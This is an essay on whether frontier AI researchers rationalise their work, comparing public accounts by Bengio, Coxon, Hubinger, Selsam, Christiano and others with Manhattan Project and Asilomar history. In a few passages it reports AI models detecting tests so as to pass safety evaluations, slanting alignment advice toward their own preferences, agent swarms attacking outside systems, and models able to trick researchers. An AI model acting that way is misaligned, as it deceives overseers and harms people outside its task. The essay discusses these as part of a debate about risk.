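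Yoshua Bengio made a more direct admission in an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, so he played down his colleagues' warnings and fell into "the trap of motivated reasoning". He told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that others would fix them in time. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he realised the field was much further along than he had assumed. The "cognitive dissonance became too much", and he decided to devote himself to reducing AI's risks.

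Much of this also fits an honest mistake. Many researchers shared Bengio's forecast, and he changed his work when it proved wrong. Someone who only wanted to justify carrying on could have switched to another reason, such as "better us than a rival". Both explanations are probably partly true, since he didn't want to examine the warnings and the general belief that powerful AI was far off made them easy to dismiss. He changed his mind when the evidence became too strong to explain away, as Ziva Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning predicts.

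The letter's date and purpose are reasons to treat Bengio's account with caution. He wrote it almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, using psychologists' terms that he may not have applied to himself at the time. He was asking staff to leave frontier companies, and said that organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safe AI, lacked "people like you". A story about a famous scientist who overcame self-deception makes that request more persuasive. But he could have made the request without admitting anything so unflattering.

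Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, who still has no concerns about human extinction. All three had a life's work to protect and could see the same public results, so pride alone can't explain why they disagree. Money alone can't explain it either, since Hinton changed his mind while Google was paying him. LeCun has also long argued, on technical grounds, that language models don't understand the physical world and won't reach human-level intelligence by getting bigger. If he is right, ChatGPT was no reason for alarm. LeCun has never said that he deceived himself, and it would be unfair to treat that as evidence that he did.

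### People who left

Jacob Coxon, 27, spent three years training new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Thompson, he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested.

Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", but told Mills the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure on it. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.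 He left for these reasons and did not accuse Anthropic of a particular wrong.

Coxon gave two explanations of why his colleagues stay. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he told Booth (2026) of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they see a decent chance that everything will spiral out of control. He also described to Mills what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead.

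Fatalism and fear of China are in tension, but neither is necessarily a rationalisation. Coxon had also just rejected both, and colleagues might see what he calls "fatalism" as realism.

His resignation does count against the strongest form of fatalism, the belief that one employee can do nothing. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). However, attention doesn't by itself slow AI development, and the next person to resign will probably get less of it.

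Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) two weeks after leaving to join METR, which independently assesses AI companies' systems. Benton describes colleagues who want to do right but feel trapped, because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, yet they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. People who describe their position this way are not hiding the danger from themselves, but they could still be wrong about who would replace them or how much difference their conscientiousness makes.

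Benton argues in the essay that restraint will not gain political support while the public cannot see what happens inside the companies, and that outside assessors can help the public see it. Benton does not describe reaching this view in a moment of revelation, and could hold it and still think that some former colleagues are right to stay.

Milmo (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October because the company's "culture is broken". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson describing his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". But he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next and not taking enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and making sure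 its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's explanation requires very little self-deception. An engineer with a launch next week can put off a safety check without persuading herself that it is unnecessary. A hurried company may therefore behave much like a self-deceiving one, even though its staff do care about safety.

Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind in September for BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to make AI beneficial. Wright (2026) reported in *'Runaway Industrialization' Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* that he feared AI could "kill us all" and thought competition was pushing alignment research aside. But he was optimistic that companies and governments could work together to avoid disaster.

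Of these four people, only Coxon had to justify capabilities research as daily work, because Benton, Robinson and Chughtai all worked on safety.

### An OpenAI researcher who changed his forecast

Daniel Selsam also worked on capabilities. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, which Wright says he wrote, appeared on 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned. Unlike Coxon, Selsam wrote as a current employee. He had worked on AI for over fifteen years, almost five at OpenAI, where he helped develop ways of training models to reason step by step and to learn from less data.

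Selsam had expected language models to become ordinary, limited tools, as earlier AI methods had after seeming mysterious at first. Models needed far more data than people do, and learned only superficially after their training ended. He no longer thinks these weaknesses limit the danger much. The models keep getting more powerful anyway, and have begun to help with the research that improves them.

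Selsam considered the models' need for data their most important weakness, and part of his job was to reduce that need. A suspicious reader could conclude that he took comfort from a limitation he was helping to remove. But a researcher may also choose a problem because it is the most important one left, and be wrong about the danger. Selsam openly acknowledges the attraction of the work, calling the prospect of AI making breakthroughs across the sciences "tantalizing".

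Selsam writes that many AI researchers accept that nobody has solved the hard version of alignment, but expect better models to help solve it. Bengio used to hold a similar belief, except that he expected other people to fix the problem. Selsam fears that models may soon slant their advice about alignment to suit their own preferences, if they don't already.

Selsam's main argument is that models are learning to recognise when people are testing them, which makes good behaviour in tests less informative. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has harmful goals, and a model without such goals would pass a safety test 99 per cent of the time. If a model with harmful goals would pass 40 per cent of the time, a pass should lower the engineer's estimate to about 15 per cent. If it would pass 97 per cent of the time because it recognises the test, a pass should barely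 lower the estimate, to just under 30 per cent.

If Selsam is right, people who want reassurance will soon find plenty of it in how models behave, though that behaviour will be nearly worthless as evidence. But the same argument means that good behaviour by future models could not allay his own fear. To avoid circular reasoning, he has to rely on existing evidence. He cites the swarms of AI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026, in which individual copies sacrificed themselves for the group. He argues that nobody would have predicted this even if they had known every mistake in the agents' training. Readers can judge that evidence without trusting his account of how models will behave later.

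### People who stay or join

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon's resignation by writing that "Jacob is correct". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. Stanciuc reported that he also said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and was not clearly on track to find one. He seems unlikely to be protecting a comfortable belief about the danger, since this is an awkward admission about his employer and about research he leads.

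Benton, who worked under Hubinger, vouches for his sincerity. Hubinger had been working on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. That is good evidence that his salary did not create his fear, but much weaker evidence of why he stays. Stanciuc argues on his behalf that stopping alone would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger's job suggests another reason. If there is no plan for aligning a superintelligence, a person who might help find one has a reason to keep looking, and at Anthropic he can use the company's models in the search. This reason is much stronger for Hubinger than for a colleague who makes the models more capable.

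In November 2025, before he started work at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an essay giving his reasons for leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded much of the work on AI risk, to help shape the character of the company's model Claude. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future. He also discussed whether working at the company would distort his judgement. This candour helps readers know where to look for bias, but it doesn't remove the bias. Babcock and colleagues found that negotiators they had warned about self-serving bias were as biased as those they hadn't.

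According to an AI-written critique that one reader posted, Carlsmith's essay did not explore how rationalisation could lead safety-minded people to adopt similar reasons for joining companies they think dangerous. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because each of them gets an interesting, well-paid job by concluding that joining is justified. It is also partly a selection effect, because people who found those reasons unconvincing took other jobs.

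The same reader objected more specifically that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of working against the company. He might have done more good as a diplomat or lobbyist, arguing for a treaty to restrain Anthropic and all its rivals. A person can weigh the arguments for and against a job fairly and still choose wrongly by leaving out the best alternative. Another reader thought Carlsmith had simply given the objections less weight than his critics did, and an essay cannot prove otherwise.

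Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit the day after Coxon resigned. He had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and had founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk".

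Other people have joined OpenAI with the same hope. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in 2024, told Vox he had joined hoping that OpenAI "would rise to the occasion", according to the forum thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. Jan Leike, who led alignment research there and left the same year, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike then went to Anthropic, so he had lost confidence in OpenAI but not in the idea of working at the frontier. Their disappointment doesn't show that Christiano is wrong, since a board member has powers they lacked. But anyone who joins because of this hope should be able to say how long they will give the company and what would count as failure.

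A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* thought that AI companies had "captured" the AI safety community, and that Christiano's association with OpenAI committed him not to discuss honestly what such companies are doing. His conduct so far counts somewhat against this claim about him. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that two months later he told an audience in Toronto that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", and discussed the attack by OpenAI's own agents. A harder test would be whether he criticises a particular decision by OpenAI's leaders while on the board.

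In the same lecture, Christiano put the chance that within a year AI leaves people "dead or enslaved", or otherwise unable to live normally, at perhaps 20 per cent. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, replies that Christiano's actions undermine his words, and asks why AI researchers who believed this wouldn't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". The question applies better to people who train the models than to Christiano, who sits on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety. Someone who believes the danger is real might reasonably want that role if the committee can stop the work.

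The belief that AI work is beneficial needs less explanation in researchers who think the danger is small or distant. One OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny. The employee felt good about speeding up AI because it helps people, and opposed a pause because it would deprive them of those benefits. But the employee would happily support a ban, agreed in advance, on dangerous kinds of superintelligence. Apart from the support for a ban, this is close to Bengio's position before ChatGPT. Bengio now calls his own version motivated reasoning, but that doesn't show that everyone else who holds the position is doing the same.

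### Memory, motives and silence

People often misjudge their own motives, even when they have nothing to hide. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. When the psychologists asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and almost everybody denied that it could have mattered. They gave plausible reasons instead, such as the quality of the knit. An AI researcher who explains a career choice made ten years ago may also be giving a plausible but mistaken reason, and so may one who confesses to having deceived himself.

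People who have changed their minds may also be tempted to judge their earlier selves too harshly. In *From Chump to Champ* (2001), Anne Wilson and Michael Ross found that people tend to criticise their earlier selves, which lets them feel that they have improved, even when their earlier ratings of themselves showed no improvement. Bengio may therefore be too hard on himself as he was in 2020. He might have been a busy scientist who had looked at the warnings, found them speculative and gone back to work.

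Every account also helps to justify something its author has done or wants others to do.

| Speaker | When he gave the account | What it helps to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Decades after his early work | Having done the work |
| Bengio | Almost four years after changing course | Asking others to leave frontier companies |
| Coxon | On leaving | Giving up the job |
| Selsam | While at OpenAI | Calling for more than a slower pace |
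| Hubinger | While at Anthropic | Staying, though he admits there is no plan |
| Carlsmith | Around the time he joined | Taking the job |
| Christiano | On joining | Taking the board seat |

People who leave have a sacrifice to justify, so people who join are not obviously less reliable about their reasons. One advantage of Carlsmith's and Christiano's accounts is that both men wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. In five years, readers can compare what they hoped for with what happened, and neither man will be able to change his original reasons to fit the outcome.

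The larger problem is that some researchers are more likely than others to explain themselves in public. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 600 are unworried, 380 are worried but stay, and 20 are worried and leave. If 2 per cent of the unworried write public accounts, along with 10 per cent of the worried who stay and half of those who leave, there will be 12 accounts from the first group, 38 from the second and 10 from the third. Someone who read all 60 would think that 80 per cent of the researchers were worried and one in six had resigned, when the true figures are 40 per cent and one in fifty.

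Contracts can keep people silent too. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after a journalist exposed it. Some people who left before then may have withheld criticism because of it.

Anonymous sources avoid some of these problems because they have no public reputation to gain. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) reports that at least 24 people at the two companies told Axios in November that researchers could not control the most advanced models. Some added that executives were out of touch with the size of the risk. This seems to conflict with Samuel Marks's impression that senior people at Anthropic are more concerned than junior ones. Both could be right if the most senior researchers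 are more worried than the executives above them, or if the complaint came mainly from OpenAI. However, these sources chose to talk to a reporter, and outsiders can't check how much each of them knew.

### Where the accounts agree

Several people telling the same story is better evidence than one, but only if they didn't get it from each other. Coxon, Hubinger, Christiano, Benton, Chughtai and Selsam all published within a single week. Benton wrote partly because of Coxon's resignation, Hubinger was replying to it, and Bengio quotes Coxon's remark about resignation as evidence. The six agree that staff feel trapped in a race, but their accounts probably amount to two or three independent observations. Hinton's 2023 remark and Leike's and Kokotajlo's 2024 statements are more independent.

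Even with that discount, the accounts make it likely that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI sincerely fear what they are building. Staff who left, staff who stayed and staff who spoke anonymously all describe this fear, even though their interests differ. The belief that rivals would carry on is probably also one of the main reasons worried people keep working there, since both Coxon and Benton heard it from colleagues in person.

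There is much less evidence of self-deception. Bengio identifies it in himself, Hinton partly does, and Coxon suspects something like it in others. Their accounts are enough to conclude that it happens to very able people in this field, but not to estimate how often. There is least evidence about people who work on making models more capable and have never written about why.

The accounts also suggest that people who stay and people who leave disagree more about their own influence than about the danger. Benton and Hubinger worked on the same team, and both fear that AI could destroy humanity. Benton concluded that an outsider could do more about it, while Hubinger is still at Anthropic.

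## The atomic bomb scientists

Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb said they did so because Nazi Germany might build one first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The work continued, and that August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The case is useful because the scientists' main stated reason disappeared while they were still working, which has not happened to AI researchers.

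### A weapon to deter Hitler

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, told the British government in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that a "super-bomb" made from a rare form of uranium would have the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They argued that no shelter would protect people from it, so the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with another. Britain therefore had to start work quickly, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the bomb. They thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use at all, because it would kill so many civilians.

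Frisch and Peierls had no information that Germany was building a bomb, and thought it quite possible that nobody there had thought of it. But they estimated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium, which a plant too small to attract attention might separate within months. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms (140 pounds) of uranium, and producing it took an enormous industrial effort. Given what they believed, their fear of a German bomb was reasonable, but their error made the race look much closer than it was.

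Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, independently reached the same argument. He had thought of the bomb in February 1939 and tried to forget it, because he believed that scientists should not make such weapons. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says the idea of deterring Hitler enabled him "to still my conscience". In a 1985 article, which Miller (2005) quotes in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, he mentions "flaws in my rationalization". The flaw he describes is that a threat would not have deterred Hitler, who might have destroyed London as his last act. Rotblat could have been wrong about that without fooling himself, although "rationalization" sounds like a confession of self-deception. He also hesitated for months, until Germany overran Poland, and someone who only wanted permission to work on the bomb would probably have found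 it sooner.

### What the scientists knew about Germany

According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. The Allies didn't know this, and sent the Alsos Mission to find out. In November 1944 the mission captured documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The historian Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that the Allies weren't fully certain until the spring of 1945.

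Rotblat had joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb for the American-led Manhattan Project. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he says the team's head, James Chadwick, told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. That was before the Strasbourg find, and the interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, questioned the date and said that Los Alamos as a whole learned much later. Rotblat was sure of the date, but a note in The New York Review of Books, based on emails with him in 2005, links his decision to leave with the Strasbourg find.

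The date affects how harshly to judge his colleagues, because they could not act on news they had not received. If most of them became sure only in the spring, they had at most a few months to reconsider before Hiroshima, during the busiest part of the project.

Rotblat had doubts much sooner. When he arrived in early 1944 and saw how much effort the bomb required even from the United States, he realised that Germany was unlikely to manage it. That March, over dinner at Chadwick's house, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. The story is credible because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start. Rotblat was shocked. Yet even he, the scientist who left for reasons of conscience, stayed for another nine months in case the Germans had found a shortcut, although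 he already thought they were unlikely to build a bomb.

Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had first accused him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. When he showed that their evidence was false, they let him go but forbade him to tell colleagues why. He said he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true. His biographer Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble". Chadwick thought having him back in Liverpool would clearly benefit British physics, and Rotblat worked on nuclear physics there for several years before moving to medicine. Leaving therefore damaged his career less than a resignation on principle might have.

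### Why the others stayed

In the 1985 article, "Leaving the Bomb Project", which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History extracts as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat asks why colleagues who had also been motivated by Germany did not leave. He reports several answers:

- *Curiosity.* This was the most common. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and would discuss how to use the bomb only after the test.
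- *Japan.* Some believed that the bomb would end the war quickly and save many American lives. They put off the question of controlling it until peace came.
- *Careers.* Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would harm their prospects.
- *Somebody else's decision.* Rotblat thought all these people were a minority. Most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

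These answers fit different explanations of why people carry on. Scientists who feared for their careers knew what they were doing and accepted it. Others had no scruples and so saw nothing to excuse, although some of them may have avoided thinking about whether the work was right. Curiosity is a motive, not a justification, and people who admit to it are hardly hiding anything. But postponing the moral debate until after the test was convenient, because by then the bomb would exist.

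Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, said something similar in 1954 at a government hearing on his security clearance. He testified that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, connects the phrase with the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer had been asked about, but Oppenheimer added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb. He also testified that the laboratory had never worked harder than after Germany surrendered. But it helped him to portray physicists as people who build things before questioning them, because the government suspected him of having obstructed the hydrogen bomb.

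Robert Wilson, who led the group in which Rotblat worked, gave a different explanation decades later in the documentary *The Day After Trinity*. He said he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated, but that the idea "simply was not in the air". If so, Wilson did not need a new excuse to continue, because he never considered stopping.

Rotblat's list has serious limits as evidence. He wrote it forty years later, after a long career campaigning against nuclear weapons, and he had left Los Alamos almost five months before Germany surrendered. He could not discuss his reasons with colleagues once he decided to leave, so he relied on earlier conversations and on what people told him long afterwards. Oppenheimer and Wilson support his claim that the work had a momentum of its own, but they can't confirm how common each answer was.

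### Japan as a new reason

The Japan answer could be a rationalisation that some scientists adopted once the German threat had gone, or it could have been sincere. The United States had been at war with Japan since December 1941, before Los Alamos existed, so Japan was already an enemy when Germany collapsed. By the summer of 1945 more than 12,000 Americans had died in the battle for Okinawa, and the armed forces were planning to invade Japan. A physicist with a brother in the Pacific had good reason to want a weapon that might end the war. Rotblat says that news of Japanese cruelty to prisoners also changed people's minds.

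But Frisch and Peierls had wanted a bomb to deter Germany from using one, whereas the new argument was for dropping it on Japan, which had no bomb. Someone who sincerely moved from the first argument to the second would want to know whether dropping the bomb was necessary, and many scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory did ask. In June 1945 a committee led by James Franck warned that a surprise attack could start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. In July Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American project, wrote a petition that he and 69 colleagues signed. They argued that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on the United States, and asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of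 Hiroshima.

Scientists at Los Alamos debated this less. Oppenheimer discouraged his staff from circulating Szilard's petition. Edward Teller declined to sign it, telling Szilard in a letter that he had "no hope of clearing" his conscience. He argued that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince the public that another war would be fatal. An advisory panel that included Oppenheimer had already concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

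The Chicago scientists had finished most of their part of the project by then, while Los Alamos was weeks away from a test. This contrast is consistent with people avoiding questions that threaten work they are absorbed in. But the Chicago scientists also had more free time, and Szilard and Franck were among them. Even the Chicago group asked only for limits on the bomb's use, not for anyone to stop building it.

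The war had also changed what people were willing to consider. In a May 1943 letter to Enrico Fermi that Rotblat quotes, Oppenheimer discussed poisoning German food with radioactive strontium, and advised against trying unless it could kill half a million men. Rotblat was sure that the same scientists would have found such a plan barbaric in peacetime. By 1945 Allied bombers had burned dozens of cities, so a scientist could accept bombing another without unusual self-deception.

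Many scientists therefore probably believed the Japan argument. The people at Los Alamos gave little thought to the alternatives, and this is stronger evidence of rationalisation than the argument itself. Max Born and Lise Meitner had not invested years in the bomb when they refused to have anything to do with it. Rotblat was, as far as anyone knows, the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on moral grounds. It may be easier to refuse such work than to give it up, or people with strong objections may never have joined.

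### Becoming comfortable with weapons

After the war, weapons work became an ordinary career. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied scientists at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). They included liberals as well as conservatives when they arrived, and many had taken the job for the equipment, the pay or the interesting physics, without thinking much about the ethics.

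Gusterson describes how they came to feel at ease with their work. New recruits waited for security clearance, then learned secrets they could not discuss with their families, so the people best placed to understand their work were colleagues who already accepted it. They learned to see nuclear weapons as a means of preventing war, and so saw building them as moral. Taking part in a nuclear test was a rite of passage. A scientist whose device worked as predicted gained status and a sense that people had these weapons under control.

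The last step contains a mistake that people in other fields could easily make. A successful test shows that a weapon explodes when it should, but it isn't evidence about whether a government will one day use the weapon. Gusterson's study supports the view that people can form beliefs that justify a job after taking it, because many of the scientists had not worked out a justification beforehand. But he applied the same analysis to the laboratory's opponents, whose communities taught them to feel afraid. Learning a belief from colleagues doesn't make it false, and nuclear deterrence may well have prevented a third world war.

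*Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, about a Cold War "doctrine of development without deployment". In Wilson's telling, some experts at universities and think tanks campaigned for arms control in public while working for weapons-makers in private. The doctrine allowed them to do both, since they could support research on a weapon and oppose its use. A person might hold that view honestly, but it also benefited Livermore and its funders.

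### Biologists who paused

Scientists have sometimes stopped work that they thought might be dangerous. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, and Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When a colleague objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. No one is known to have broken the moratorium.

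Several things made this pause easier than stopping work on the bomb would have been:

- It lasted about seven months and covered only a few experiments, so researchers could do other things in the meantime.
- Only a small number of laboratories had mastered the technique, and most depended on public grants, which funders could withhold.
- Almost nobody was making money from it yet. Genentech, the first big company in the field, dates from 1976.
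- No enemy seemed to be ahead. The Soviet Union was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons, but Western biologists did not know that.

The biologists also had selfish reasons to pause. An accident would probably have harmed people in their own laboratories first, and they hoped to avoid stricter rules from politicians by writing the rules themselves. So their restraint doesn't show that they were more honest with themselves than the physicists were.

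### The bomb and AI

The legal scholar Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searches Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for reasons why people might build superintelligence while fearing it. The reasons Tallarita finds include a belief that discoveries are inevitable, fear that the enemy will get there first, and the prestige that nuclear weapons bring to a state. Another is that people who understand a catastrophe in theory may not feel that it could really happen. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he didn't think it likely. Tallarita admits to a similar failing, having read about the danger of superintelligence in 2015 without changing any major life choice. Because Tallarita does not build AI, this detachment can't be only an excuse for building it.

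Tallarita also quotes Chadwick, who realised in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "inevitable" and began taking sleeping pills. In 1969 he said he had taken them every night for 28 years. Believing that the bomb was inevitable does not seem to have eased his conscience.

Tallarita concludes from these parallels that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it. The history supports this less than it seems to, because Germany had capable physicists and did not build a bomb. The Soviet Union built one in 1949 with the help of a design that spies had taken from Los Alamos, so the Manhattan Project helped to create the rival bomb that its defenders could later call inevitable.

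Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws almost the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and a matching responsibility. Their influence was greater early on. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum helped persuade the British government that a bomb was feasible, and British findings then spurred on the Americans. By 1945, Rotblat's departure did not delay the project and Szilard's petition had no effect.

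Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. At least four differences between the two cases also limit what these analogies can show about AI researchers.

| | Atomic bomb | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | A world war against a known enemy | Peacetime competition between companies and countries |
| Who decides | The government | Mostly company leaders |
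| Purpose | A weapon | A product with many uses |
| Financial stake | Salaries | Salaries and company shares |

The war gave the physicists a better excuse than AI researchers have. Germany had already conquered most of Europe, and the Allies could have lost the war by underestimating its bomb programme. Secrecy kept Rotblat's resignation from influencing anyone, whereas Jacob Coxon could explain publicly why he was leaving Anthropic. The physicists could not have stopped the project by agreeing among themselves, because the state controlled it and Groves could have looked for replacements. The leaders of AI companies can stop their own companies, though not their competitors.

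The difference in purpose makes it harder to judge whether AI researchers are rationalising. Once the bomb was no longer needed for deterrence or the war with Japan, it was of little use to a scientist who wanted to do good. An AI model can help to cure diseases whatever China does, so a researcher who loses one reason for building it may sincerely hold others.

Of the differences between the physicists and AI researchers, money should worry AI companies most. The physicists had no financial stake in the bomb, yet curiosity, loyalty and the pressure of work were enough to keep nearly all of them at Los Alamos. Researchers at frontier companies have the same reasons to stay, and many would also give up a fortune by leaving.

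## Telling rationalisation from honest belief, and reducing it

Outsiders cannot see why a researcher holds a belief, but they can test for things that honest believers do more often than rationalisers. None of these tests is decisive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of honest believers and 40 per cent of rationalisers would pass a test. A listener who first thought honesty and rationalisation equally likely should put the chance of honesty at 67 per cent after a pass and 25 per cent after a fail. Five such tests suit AI companies and their staff, and by late 2026 the public record was large enough to try them.

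### When the stated reason goes away

If a reason is what keeps someone working, they should stop or change course when it disappears. Joseph Rotblat did so at Los Alamos, but nearly all his colleagues carried on. The closest AI equivalent came in September 2026, when the leaders of several competing companies backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. AI companies had long said they couldn't slow down because their competitors wouldn't.

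Later that month, the LessWrong user rahulxyz (2026) objected in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the companies had kept releasing stronger models, as they had after their leaders signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023. The post advised readers to ignore whatever the companies say about risk.

Two weeks was a short time to judge by, since those models must have been nearly ready. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build its models.

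That is a partial pass for Anthropic. The other leaders had only endorsed a slowdown, so the reason for racing had weakened but not disappeared. A law that bound every American company would be a clearer test, because anyone who still wanted to keep the old pace would need a new reason. But a person with several good reasons can lose one and rightly carry on, so a fail is the strongest evidence of rationalisation when the person said beforehand which reason mattered.

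### Which came first

A belief that someone held before profiting from it can't have started as an excuse for the profit. Alexander uses this point against the theory that AI executives invented the danger. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei was not working in technology, he took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence that fills a 62-page transcript. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that competing organisations could be made to cooperate. That year Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

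These records are much better evidence than memories, because nobody could have written them to help Anthropic's share price. Other people outside the companies were worried just as early. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a co-founder of AI Impacts recalls joining an AI risk research institute in 2014, when most people around her thought the danger was at least a decade away.

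But Amodei's early statements are about the danger of AI, while the belief that needs explaining is that he should build it. In a podcast that rahulxyz quotes, Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than other organisations. Later, in November 2026, he wrote that his strategy works best for the company in the lead. He may have learned something in between, but the later view also suits a company that has taken the lead.

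Sam Altman's case shows another limit. He wrote publicly about the risk of extinction about ten months before OpenAI's launch in December 2015. A commenter on *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* thought he had acted like someone who stressed the risk to win funding and played it down once that was more profitable. The post's author guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. Both could be right, since someone can sincerely hold a belief and gradually lose it when it conflicts with their interests.

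### The same argument from a rival

People can check their own reasoning by imagining someone they distrust making the same argument. The argument that careful companies should stay ahead is a good one to test this way. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends a version of it against the view that worried companies and employees should "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness". Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants safety-minded companies to pause together when they are close to superintelligence, use whatever lead they have (six months, for example) for alignment research, and release their system just before less careful competitors catch up.

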